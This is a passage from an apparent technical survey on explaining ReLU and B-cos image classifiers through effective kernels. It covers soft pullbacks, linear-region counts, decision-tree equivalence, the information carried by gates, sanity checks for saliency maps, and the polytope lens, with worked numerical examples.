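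The iterative method, PullbackAscent, repeatedly changes the image in the direction of its soft pullback and recomputes the pullback, usually for five steps. The map is the total change to the image. On ResNet-50, its infidelity was 5.4, compared with 29.5 for the same procedure using gradients. After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. Such pictures show what the network responds to for a class, but they can contain patterns that were not in the original image. Maps for different classes also resembled each other more than gradient-based maps did, which Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest may reflect features that classes share.

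Soft pullbacks are fast to compute. For ten images on ResNet-50, one pullback took 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.06 for a gradient and 2.6 for SmoothGrad. But soft pullbacks do not reproduce the network's activations, as the two-layer example shows, and they do not model the contributions of biases, which can make up most of a class score.

### The B-cos transform

Instead of modifying the backward pass, B-cos networks change how each unit computes its output. An ordinary unit without a bias computes

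w · x = |w| |x| cos(x, w),

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. The unit can increase its output by aligning its weights with the input, but also by making them longer. The B-cos transform scales the weights to length 1, which gives a vector ŵ, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

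The size of the output is |x| |cos(x, ŵ)|^B. It cannot exceed |x|, and it reaches this maximum only if the weights point in the same direction as the input or in the opposite one. A larger B reduces the output more when alignment is poor. At a cosine of 0.6, the output is 60% of its maximum with B = 1, 36% with B = 2 and 28% with B = 2.5. For B above 1, the transform is also nonlinear, so the network can work without ReLUs.

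For a given input, we can hold the cosine factor fixed and multiply it into the weights. If x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the cosine is 0.6, so the effective weights are (0.6, 0) and the unit's output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. With the cosine factors fixed, the layers combine into one effective kernel, as in other bias-free networks.

### Why a high score requires alignment

The argument for a single unit extends to a deep network. Each row of a layer's frozen matrix has a length of at most 1, since the row is a weight vector of length 1 times a factor of at most 1. A matrix with m such rows can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most √m. The effective kernel of a class score therefore has a length of at most

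M = √(m₁ m₂ ⋯),

with one factor for each hidden layer. (In convolutional layers, overlapping patches make M larger but do not change the argument.) If θ is the angle between the effective kernel and the image, then

score = |kernel| |x| cos θ ≤ M |x| cos θ.

A positive score at 90% of the maximum M |x| thus requires a cosine of at least 0.9. The score could reach the maximum only if every unit in a layer aligned with the same input, which would make the units' weights identical apart from the sign. A useful network needs units that respond to different patterns, so its scores stay below the maximum. The bound explains why training pushes the kernels towards the input, but it does not guarantee that they align closely.

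Böhle and colleagues train the networks with a loss that rewards a high score for the correct class and low scores for the others. Their networks receive each colour channel twice, as its value and as 1 minus its value. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can contribute to the score. This encoding also lets one turn a pixel's effective weights back into a colour. The published pictures show only pixels whose total contribution is positive, so they look cleaner than the full kernels.

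### Accuracy and localisation

To measure localisation, Böhle and colleagues combine nine images of different classes in a 3-by-3 grid. For each class, they multiply the effective weights by the input and measure the share of positive contributions that falls on the correct image. A map with no information about location would score about 11%.

On CIFAR-10, increasing B from 1 to 2.5 improved localisation considerably but lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 was 0.6 points more accurate than the conventional network, while the B-cos versions of the other three architectures were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate than their conventional counterparts. The B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run.

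*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* later added normalisation layers without biases. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy, 0.2 points below the conventional network. Its localisation score was 90.2%, compared with about 27% for integrated gradients on the conventional ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, lost 5.0 points of accuracy and the smallest vision transformer lost 10.3, while the largest transformers lost less than one point.

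Even with alignment, kernels can correctly show what a network computes and still be hard to interpret. For example, some B-cos networks used the edges of the image to add a large positive amount to every class score, then used the object to subtract from the scores of the wrong classes. Changing the training targets for the wrong classes made the networks rely on positive evidence from the object instead.

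### Converting trained classifiers

*B-cosification* converts a trained classifier instead of training one from scratch. It keeps the weights and ReLUs, sets B to 2, removes the biases and then continues training. To take the doubled colour channels, the first layer uses half of each original weight for a colour and minus half for its inverse. After normalisation, the inverse channel is the negative of the original, so this change doesn't affect the layer's output.

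| Network | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | B-cosified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Largest vision transformer | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

Across 12 networks, the converted versions were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and matched those networks' accuracy about five times faster. But the strongest classifier in the table lost 3.6 points. Localisation improved by 33 to 71 points over the original networks.

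An experiment with ResNet-18 measured the effect of the biases separately. The original network had a localisation score of 21.4%. Setting B = 2 and keeping the biases raised the score to 47.2%, and removing the biases raised it further to 87.6%. Accuracy was almost the same with and without biases. This complicates the view of Satkiewicz and colleagues that biases matter little for finding the patterns a unit responds to. However, their argument is about an existing network, whereas this network had to learn to work without biases, which also changed its weights.

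Satkiewicz and colleagues take their results as a sign that ordinary classifiers already contain meaningful alignment between weights and inputs. The conversions lend this some support because the kernels resembled those of B-cos networks after only one epoch of further training. In 2026, *B-cos GNNs* extended the transform to networks that process graphs, such as molecules. It reports small losses in accuracy, and its explanations match the parts of the graphs known to be relevant better than the explanations from the other methods it compares.

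### What each remedy gives up

| Method | Does the kernel reproduce the score? | Which network does it describe? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effective kernel | Yes, with the effective bias | The original | Hard to read |
| SmoothGrad | No | The original, averaged over nearby images | Many backward passes |
| Soft pullback | No | The original, with softer gates | The choice of temperatures |
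| B-cos or B-cosification | Yes, without a bias | A new one | Training, and often some accuracy |

The localisation scores of soft pullbacks and B-cos networks are not comparable, because they come from different metrics and different mosaics.

Unlike the exact kernel of a ReLU network, a B-cos kernel does not predict how the score responds to a small change in the image, because the change also alters the cosines. In the example with x = (3, 4), the second input has an effective weight of 0, but a small increase in it lowers the output by 0.29 times the increase, because it turns the input vector away from the weight vector.

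The best remedy depends on whether one can replace the classifier. A B-cos network is a good choice for a new system whose decisions people will need to check. It cannot explain a mistake that an existing classifier made, because it has different weights and may not make the same mistake. To explain such a mistake, one has to combine the existing classifier's exact kernel, which is hard to read, with softened versions that are only approximate.

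## How many effective convolutions does a network contain?

The methods so far explain one image at a time. If a network had only a few effective kernels, we could instead describe it completely by listing each kernel with the images to which it applies. Such a list fits in a table for the small example networks, but for a real network even its length is hard to determine.

In the two-layer example, each output depends on two gates and has one of four kernels: [1, 1, −2], [1, −1, 0], [0, 2, −2] or [0, 0, 0]. In general, n gates allow at most 2ⁿ slope patterns. The three-layer example has three gates in the first layer and two in the second, so the upper bound is 2⁵ = 32 patterns, of which only eight can occur.

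Each first-layer gate compares a pixel with its right-hand neighbour. The value can rise or fall at each of the three steps between the four pixels, whatever happens at the others, so the three gates are independent and form eight patterns. Each second-layer value is h + 2h′, where h and h′ are neighbouring first-layer outputs after the ReLU. Neither output is negative, so the sum is positive exactly when at least one of them is. The first layer's gates therefore determine the second layer's, and the second layer adds no new patterns.

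| First-layer gates | Second-layer gates | Effective kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | [1, −1, 0, 0] |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | [0, 3, −3, 0] |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | [0, 0, 2, −2] |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | [1, 2, −3, 0] |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | [1, −1, 2, −2] |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | [0, 3, −1, −2] |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | [1, 2, −1, −2] |

If the second kernel has a negative weight, the first-layer gates may not determine the second-layer gates. With K₁ = [1, −2], the second-layer value is h − 2h′, whose sign depends on the sizes of h and h′ when both are positive. The network then has 13 possible slope patterns but only seven different effective kernels, partly because the four patterns that close both second-layer gates all give the zero kernel. The number of slope patterns is therefore only an upper limit on the number of effective kernels.

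### One receptive field or the whole image

If the two-layer network runs on a one-dimensional image of 224 pixels, the first layer has 223 independent gates, so the whole image has 2²²³ possible slope patterns, or about 10⁶⁷. Yet each of the 222 values in the second feature map has one of the same four kernels. Only their arrangement varies, and some arrangements are impossible because neighbouring values share a gate. For example, the second gate of [1, −1, 0] is closed, so the next kernel can only be [0, 2, −2] or [0, 0, 0].

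Counts of affine regions normally refer to the whole image. The number of activation patterns within one receptive field is more useful for understanding a feature map, because the same rule selects the kernel at every position away from the borders.

The smaller count can still be very large. In the earlier colour-image example, which has three 3-by-3 layers and 64 channels in each of the first two, one value after the third layer depends on 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 first-layer gates and 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 second-layer gates.

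### Region counts for convolutional layers

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derived the first region counts specifically for convolutional networks. It defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share a slope pattern, so counting regions means counting the patterns that can occur. It gives the exact maximum number of regions for a single ReLU layer.

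One of their examples has a three-pixel input and d kernels of width 2, so each kernel fits in two positions. With d = 1, this is the first layer of the two-layer example, restricted to one receptive field.

| Kernels | Gates | Conceivable patterns | Maximum for a fully connected layer | Maximum for the convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 42 | 40 |
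| 8 | 16 | 65,536 | 697 | 585 |

The gaps arise from how the gates divide the space of images. Each gate switches along a flat boundary. If the boundaries are in general position, the number of regions equals the number of sets of boundaries, including the empty set, whose directions are independent. Three pixels allow at most three independent directions, so six gates in a fully connected layer give 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 = 42 regions. In the convolutional layer, all boundaries from one kernel position involve the same two pixels, so at most two of them can be independent. This excludes two of the 42 sets, one for each position.

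The general formula is

R = Σ Π C(d, tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the number of boundaries chosen at position i, and C(d, tᵢ) is the number of ways to choose them from d kernels. The sum includes every choice in which no group of positions has more boundaries than the input values it covers. In the example, this gives d³ + d² + d + 1. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the average over random weights and biases equals this maximum, so a layer needs no special weights to reach it.

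For a fixed input size, the number of regions grows as a power of d, with the number of input values as the exponent. This is much slower than 2 to the number of gates, but the number of regions can still be very large when there are many input values. In the colour example above, the receptive field has 147 input values. The formula for fully connected layers, which is also an upper bound for convolutional ones, limits the 1,600 first-layer gates to about 10²¹² patterns, compared with about 10⁴⁸² if every on/off combination were possible.

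For deeper networks, Xiong and colleagues have only upper and lower bounds, which can be far apart. They counted regions in a network with four input pixels, two first-layer kernels and up to eight second-layer kernels by drawing two billion random inputs. With one second-layer kernel, they found 170 regions, between bounds of 32 and 220. With eight, they found 4,822, between bounds of 4,680 and 819,115. Random inputs can miss small regions, so the true maximum may be higher.

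The bounds imply that a deep convolutional network can have many more regions than a one-layer network with about as many parameters, and also more than a comparable fully connected network. We can infer little about individual feature maps from the second comparison. Xiong and colleagues simplify that comparison by using 1-by-1 kernels, which process each pixel separately. With three colours and 16 such kernels, a pixel has 697 possible patterns, and a 32-by-32 image has 697¹⁰²⁴, or about 10²⁹¹¹. The total is so large because the layer applies its 64 parameters at 1,024 pixels, and the numbers of possible patterns at each pixel multiply. If the next layer also has 1-by-1 kernels, each of its values still has at most 697 effective kernels.

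These theorems do not cover pooling, padding or fully connected layers. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks With Piecewise Linear Activations* (Xiong et al., 2024) extends the counts from ReLU to other piecewise-linear activations.

### Typical networks have far fewer regions

A typical deep network may have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the average number of patterns before training is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this bound is 96² = 9,216 patterns, compared with 2⁹⁶ conceivable ones. In their experiments, the bound also held during training, even when networks had to memorise their data.

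Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2022), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, obtain a similar result for a path through the input space. Under their assumptions, the expected density of regions along the path grows at most in proportion to depth times width. So as one image fades into another, the effective kernel changes far less often than one would expect from the number of conceivable patterns.

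Xiong and colleagues left open the average for deep convolutional networks. They expect it to be harder to find than in the fully connected case because the gates in a convolutional layer share weights, which makes their boundaries depend on each other.

Counting the regions of a particular network is also hard. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), any algorithm that can do this for every network with a fixed depth of two or more hidden layers needs at least exponential time in the number of inputs, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Exact counts therefore exist only for networks with few inputs.

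### Exact counts in trained networks

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lists every affine region within a chosen box of inputs. For the first layer, the tool uses linear programming to find the gates that can switch inside the box. It starts in one region and crosses boundaries into neighbouring regions until it finds no new ones. It then repeats the search inside each region for the next layer, using the effective weights that apply there.

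For trained networks with a single fully connected hidden layer, they found these numbers of regions:

| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

With 64 units and five inputs, there are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible patterns. The formula for a fully connected layer gives a maximum of 8.3 million regions in the entire input space, and the tool found about a quarter that many inside the box. The count rises steeply with the number of inputs, and even a small colour image has thousands of inputs.

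Skip connections also increased the count. After 5,000 passes through the training data, a network with four of them had 21,263 regions, compared with 7,026 for the same network without them.

The method can handle convolutional layers, but Wei and colleagues used it on convolutional image classifiers only to draw two-dimensional plots. For classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, they chose two input values at random and plotted the regions as those values varied. The regions formed more regular, often grid-like patterns in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones. A plot for a CIFAR-10 image covers only two of its 3,072 values, so it doesn't show how many kernels the network has.

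Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes the number of regions in *Expressivity Saturation*. They trained fully connected networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units on random points with random labels. Before training, a network had about 1,150 regions within the square that contained the data. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network trained on 500 points had 3,929 regions, one trained on 5,000 points had 452, and one trained on 10,000 points had 68. The network trained on 10,000 points also failed to form a useful boundary between the classes.

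More data to memorise thus led to fewer regions, although the network's capacity was the same. Qi and colleagues call this expressivity saturation. Random labels are an artificial task, so the collapse may not occur in classifiers that learn successfully. The study also included no convolutional layers. But it shows that one cannot infer the number of regions in a trained network from its architecture.

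They also found that networks need many more units in practice than in theory. By their bound, a network with three hidden layers needs at least five hidden units to represent a one-dimensional function with 16 straight pieces. The smallest networks that learned such a function had 144.

### Every network as a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests in which each answer determines the next test, and the last leads to a leaf containing the result. Aytekin argues that every neural network is equivalent to such a tree. Each gate becomes a test of whether an effective kernel times the input, plus the effective bias, is greater than zero. The answer determines a slope, which becomes part of the effective kernels in later tests. Each leaf contains the kernel and bias that give the network's output.

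In the three-layer example with pixels p, q, r and s, the first three tests are p > q, q > r and r > s. If the first two answers are yes and no, the fourth test uses the kernel [1, −1, 0], which repeats the test p > q, so the answer must be yes. If the first two answers are both yes, the fourth test is p + q > 2r, which follows from p > q > r. Removing all branches with impossible answers reduces the tree from 32 leaves to the eight in the first table.

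In a convolutional network, many tests involve only part of the image, and the first layer repeats the same tests at every position. The tree for a whole image therefore contains many copies of the same small tree, and their leaf counts multiply, as the numbers of slope patterns did above.

Aytekin converted two toy networks into decision trees. One network approximates y = x², and its tree has 16 leaves, but only five remain after impossible branches are removed. Such a large reduction is easiest with a single input, because every test compares x with a threshold and many combinations of results are contradictory. The other network separates two interlocking half-moons of points in a plane. Aytekin also derived the convolutional case but did not test it, since both networks are fully connected.

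The claims about what the tree achieves weakened within two weeks. The abstract of the first version, from 11 October 2022, called the black-box view of neural networks "obsolete". The third version, from 25 October, says only that the work "paves the way" to tackling their black-box nature. It still claims that the equivalence holds for any activation function, but a smooth activation has infinitely many slopes, so an exact tree would need infinitely many branches.

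### Is the tree too large to be useful?

A decision tree that is exactly equivalent to a network can still be too large to read. Aytekin acknowledges that 64 gates allow 2⁶⁴ branches. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has 224 × 224 × 64 gates, or about 3.2 million.

A second problem is that a leaf may apply to only one image. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a variety of networks, almost every affine region contains at most one training example. A list of leaves would then be little more than a list of images, each with its own kernel. However, simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification did fairly well using only the slope patterns, so images with similar patterns tend to belong to the same class. The similarity between patterns could be more useful for understanding a network than its individual leaves.

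One reply to the size objection is to prune the tree. Removing branches that no input can reach keeps the tree exact for every input, but the region counts suggest that far too many branches would remain for an image network. Removing branches that no image in a data set uses makes the tree much smaller, but it may then have no branch for a new image.

Another reply is to follow only the path that a given image takes. This avoids building the tree and takes one test per gate. But following one path is the same as computing one effective kernel, and it gives no overview of the others.

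### What RENTT achieved

RENTT, the conversion method by Monke and colleagues, builds only the branches that a given data set uses. They compared it with ECDT, an earlier conversion algorithm, on three small data sets of tables rather than images. For n hidden units, RENTT's running time grew roughly as n^1.3 to n^1.5, while ECDT's grew as about n^19. They estimate by extrapolation that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory for 10,000 hidden units.

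The largest network in their tests of explanations had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. Their derivation covers convolution and max pooling, but their program converts only fully connected networks. Measured in gates, the first layer of VGG-16 is more than 300 times as large as even the extrapolated size.

Monke and colleagues also consider the finished trees too complex to read directly, since each test can involve every input. They instead report gradient times input, which they computed 300 to 500 times faster than LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. But gradient times input can be computed for a ReLU network without a tree, so its speed is not a reason to build one.

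The tree can still show how a network uses its capacity. It records how many data points reach each leaf, which helps identify regions where the network had little training data. Some trees showed that the network used a single affine function for all the data, and Monke and colleagues suggest that such networks may have been more complex than the task required.

The pruned tree reproduces the network exactly for the data used to build it. If a new input has a slope pattern that those data lack, the original network is needed to add the missing branch. This would probably happen often with image classifiers, because if almost every training image has its own slope pattern, most new images will have patterns missing from the tree.

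## Does an effective kernel explain why a feature map responded?

An effective kernel reproduces a feature-map value exactly, but someone who asks why the value is high or low usually also wants to know what would have changed it. In the two-layer example with the image (3, 1, 2, 0), the first output is 2 and its effective kernel is [1, −1, 0]. Lowering the third pixel from 2 to 0 raises the output to 4, even though that pixel's weight in the kernel is zero.

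```
image                  3    1    2    0       3    1    0    0
after K0 = [1, -1]       2   -1    2            2    1    0
after ReLU               2    0    2            2    1    0
first output                2                      4
effective kernel        [1, -1, 0]             [1, 1, -2]
```

The middle value of the first layer is the second pixel minus the third. In the original image it is −1, so its gate is closed. As the third pixel falls, the output stays at 2 until the pixel drops below 1. Then the gate opens, and the output rises by 2 for each further unit the pixel falls. The kernel's weight of zero on the third pixel is correct for small changes. But the kernel is computed with the gates fixed, so it doesn't show that the third pixel affected the output by keeping this gate closed.

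### How much information do the gates hold?

Leaving the gates out of an explanation does little harm if they hold little of what the network has learned. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this using pairs of networks with the same architecture. The first is a ReLU network that supplies the gates. The second also receives the image, but multiplies each value it computes by the corresponding gate from the first network instead of using its own gates.

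In the main experiment, they trained an ordinary ReLU network, froze it, and used its gates in the second network, which they trained from random weights. They then repeated this with gates from an untrained network. The table gives the accuracy on new images.

| Network and data | Training algorithm | Untrained gates | Trained gates | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
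| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

Untrained gates still depend on the image, so networks can do fairly well with them. In the last row, trained gates close 95% of the gap between untrained gates and the ordinary network. Gates from earlier in training gave intermediate results, from 72% after 10 passes through the data to 79.4% after 60. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. The results for networks with average pooling fit that conclusion, but in the second row trained gates close only half the gap.

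The retrained network has the same gates as the original but different weights, so its effective kernels generally differ too. This means that different sets of kernels can work about equally well with the same gates. The weights still matter, because the retrained network had to learn new ones from labelled images before it could use the gates.

In a follow-up, *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) gave the second network a constant 1 at every pixel instead of the image, while the first network still received the real image. For a four-layer convolutional network with an accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10, this did not significantly change its accuracy. The image now affects the output only through the gates, so once the gates are fixed, the effective kernel is zero everywhere.

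In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the question to networks with smooth activations. They separated each unit's output into its sign and size. In a ReLU network, the signs correspond to the gates. They first built a classifier that uses only the signs in the last hidden layer, and classifies an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar signs. When the network was wide and deep enough, this classifier was about as accurate as the full network.

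They then changed signs and sizes separately. Flipping 20% of the signs in a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, which is chance. Replacing every size with a random number, while restoring the original signs at every layer, left the accuracy at 93–95%. A fully connected ReLU network that reads house numbers lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy when its sizes were random.

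The comparison favours the signs in two ways. First, errors from flipped signs spread through later layers, whereas errors in the sizes do not, because the signs are restored. In the fully connected network with random sizes, the output depends on the image only through the signs of the last hidden layer, and the network needed the original sizes to compute those signs. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a network could find the right signs without the original sizes. Second, flipping the sign of a positive ReLU output produces a negative number, which a ReLU never outputs, whereas closing the gate would produce zero. The collapse at 20% may therefore exaggerate the effect of wrong gates.

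Even so, both groups' results suggest that the gates carry much of the information about an image's class, so an explanation that takes the gates as given can leave out much of what the network learned.

### Explaining the gates with their own kernels

As in the decision tree, each gate tests a value that has its own effective kernel. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this in OpenBox, a method that calculates the affine function of an input's region in closed form and explains the classification by that function's weights.

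To explain why the input lies in that region, OpenBox lists the inequalities that define the region, one or more for each gate. It removes those that follow from the others and shows the weights of the rest, which Chu and colleagues call polytope boundary features. (A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as an affine region.)

In the example, the receptive field contains pixels p, q and r, and the region is defined by the inequalities p − q > 0 and q − r ≤ 0. The output equals p − q because p is larger than q and r is at least as large as q. The explanation now includes r, which has a weight of −1 in the second inequality.

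Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with ten hidden units that distinguish two kinds of clothing or accessories in small grey images. Ten gates allow 1,024 patterns, but only 23 occurred in the network for coats and pullovers, and 78 in the one for ankle boots and bags. Setting the pixels with the largest kernel weights to zero changed the predictions more than zeroing those with the largest LIME weights, so the kernels identified pixels that affected the predictions.

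The weights for coats and pullovers looked cluttered at first. After the network was trained with non-negative, mostly zero weights, these weights highlighted parts such as a coat's collar, and accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. The boundary features also looked like pieces of clothing.

These networks have very few gates to explain. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region contained more than 98% of the training images, so a single linear classifier handled nearly all of them. By contrast, one value after the third layer in the earlier colour-image example depends on 2,176 gates. Removing redundant inequalities would shorten the list, but it could still contain hundreds of kernels, and the kernels for second-layer gates depend on gates in the first layer.

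### Weights and patterns can differ

A kernel can be misleading even if no gate is involved. A weight may be large only because it cancels something irrelevant, so the weights need not look like the pattern that a unit detects. Haufe and colleagues made this point about linear models in 2014, and Kindermans and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2017.

Suppose an object of brightness s appears only in the first of two pixels, while glare of brightness g affects both equally. The pixels are then s + g and g, and the kernel [1, −1] measures the object's brightness exactly, because (s + g) − g = s. The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although the second pixel contains nothing of the object. A brighter object changes the image by the pattern (1, 0), not [1, −1]. Multiplying each weight by its pixel doesn't isolate the object either. If s = 2 and g = 3, the image is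 (5, 3) and the pixels' shares of the response are (5, −3), most of which is glare that cancels out in the sum.

The reply is that the kernel and the pattern answer different questions. The kernel shows how the unit computes its value, and the second pixel is necessary for that. Without it, the output would be 5 instead of 2. To find the pattern, one can measure over many images how each pixel varies with the output:

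pattern value = covariance of pixel and output / variance of output.

If the object and the glare vary independently, this gives 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. If bright objects tend to appear in strong glare, the second pixel also gets a positive value, so the result depends on the choice of images as well as on the unit. In a deep network, the kernel changes between images, so a covariance over all the images mixes the effects of many kernels.

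Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, found a related kind of cancellation in the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-11. They fixed each network's gates and computed the input patterns that the resulting linear function amplifies most. These patterns had considerable weights on the background, but much of the background cancelled out when they multiplied the weights by the image and added the products across the colour channels at each pixel. This procedure is therefore useful when contributions cancel within a pixel. In the glare example they cancel between pixels, so the map still shows both contributions.

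### Maps that survive randomisation

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, working back from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps after each step. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. They measured similarity by the rank order of the pixels, local image structure, and the directions of edges, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

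The table combines their findings on the first test with those of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that discusses the same pictures.

| Method | What happens to the map as the weights become random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, which is the effective kernel in a ReLU network | It changes greatly |
| Grad-CAM | It changes |
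| SmoothGrad | It changes, but ends as a noisy picture of edges |
| Gradient times input | The outline of the object stays visible |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The object stays visible after several blocks of layers |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | It hardly changes |

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail most clearly. The textbook describes both as essentially edge detectors. Both methods modify the backward rules, so they do not compute the effective kernel, and their failure is not evidence against it.

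The result for gradient times input is more relevant here. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* shows a handwritten 3 that remained visible in the map of a network fitted to randomised data. Black pixels have the value zero and get no share of the output, so the digit stands out even if the weights are random. In a bias-free ReLU network, the map's values sum exactly to the output with or without training, so an exact map can show an object that the network has not learned to recognise. The paper's modified version of the method removed the digit from the map.

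The effective kernel passes the test, but this is weak evidence that it explains anything. It consists of the network's own derivatives, so it is bound to change when the weights do, even if a person can't learn anything from it.

Similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* also measures the distance between the sets of weighted routes behind two maps. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike, because much of the difference between the routes disappeared when the method added them up at each pixel. The result supports the backward calculation but not the map, which is normally all a user sees.

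### Kernels that change abruptly

The abrupt changes that make classifier kernels hard to interpret also affect the maps built from them. In the two-layer example, suppose the first two pixels are 3 and 1, and the third falls from 1.01 to 0.99.

| Third pixel | Output | Effective kernel | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.00 | [1, −1, 0] | (3, −1, 0) |
| 0.99 | 2.02 | [1, 1, −2] | (3, 1, −1.98) |

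The output barely changes, but the second pixel switches from lowering it to raising it, and the third pixel goes from no share to a large negative one. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues showed that people can exploit such instability in real networks by altering an image imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation becomes very different. This is a serious problem if someone uses the map to check a decision, because whoever supplies the image can influence the map.

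Chu and colleagues answer that their explanations are consistent within each affine region. Using ten-unit networks, they compared the kernels of test images with those of their nearest neighbours. About half of the pairs had identical kernels, and LIME's explanations were less consistent. But in larger networks almost every training image can have its own region, as the previous section showed, and an attacker only has to move an image across a region boundary to change its kernel.

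The softened gates of Satkiewicz and colleagues make the map more stable, but the sum is no longer exact. One can also keep the exact kernel and report which gates are close to switching. In the example, the value at the middle gate is −0.01 or 0.01. If users saw the kernels for both states of that gate, they would know that the sign of the second pixel's weight depends on a tiny difference.

### The polytope lens

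*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes affine regions as the basic elements for describing a network. Researchers usually describe networks by single units or by directions, which are weighted combinations of units. But a unit can respond to unrelated things; one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions also leave out the scale of the activations. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number leaves their direction unchanged but can switch later gates and so change the predicted class.

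Two neighbouring regions normally differ by a single gate, so their affine functions should be similar unless the weights involved are unusually large. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar functions. They mostly study regions in a hidden layer's activation space rather than in image space. For one late layer of InceptionV1, the activation space has 40,768 dimensions. Turning the affine functions into pictures would require combining them with the effective kernels of the earlier layers.

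They made three predictions and tested them on InceptionV1, and partly on the language model GPT-2.

The first was that small regions of the activation space have a single meaning, even where a unit or direction has several. When they grouped similar activations from a middle layer of InceptionV1, most groups had one meaning, such as a particular kind of animal. In GPT-2, grouping the slope patterns alone also produced groups with a single meaning. However, in both networks, the directions found by a standard method also mostly had a single meaning. These regions may therefore add less than the examples of confusing units suggest.

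They also expected more region boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure this, they divided the number of gates that differed between two images by the distance between the images' activations. This density was lower within a class in the trained network, but not in the untrained one. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output.

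The last prediction was that, as one scales a layer's activations, the predicted class would change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero. Scaling the activations up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed often.

The predicted class can change even within one region, where the network's affine function stays the same. Suppose two classes have the scores 2t and t + 3 in a region, where t is the scale of the activations. The second class has the higher score when t is below 3, and the first has the higher score when t is above 3, although the weights and constants in both scores stay the same.

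Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the gains are worth the added complexity. They also note that regions do not yet provide features one can understand independently of each other.

### What a fuller account would contain

For the two-layer network, a complete explanation is short because it needs only four kernels and the two comparisons between neighbouring pixels that select among them. A trained feature map has far too many kernels to list, but one could approximate such an explanation from a large set of images.

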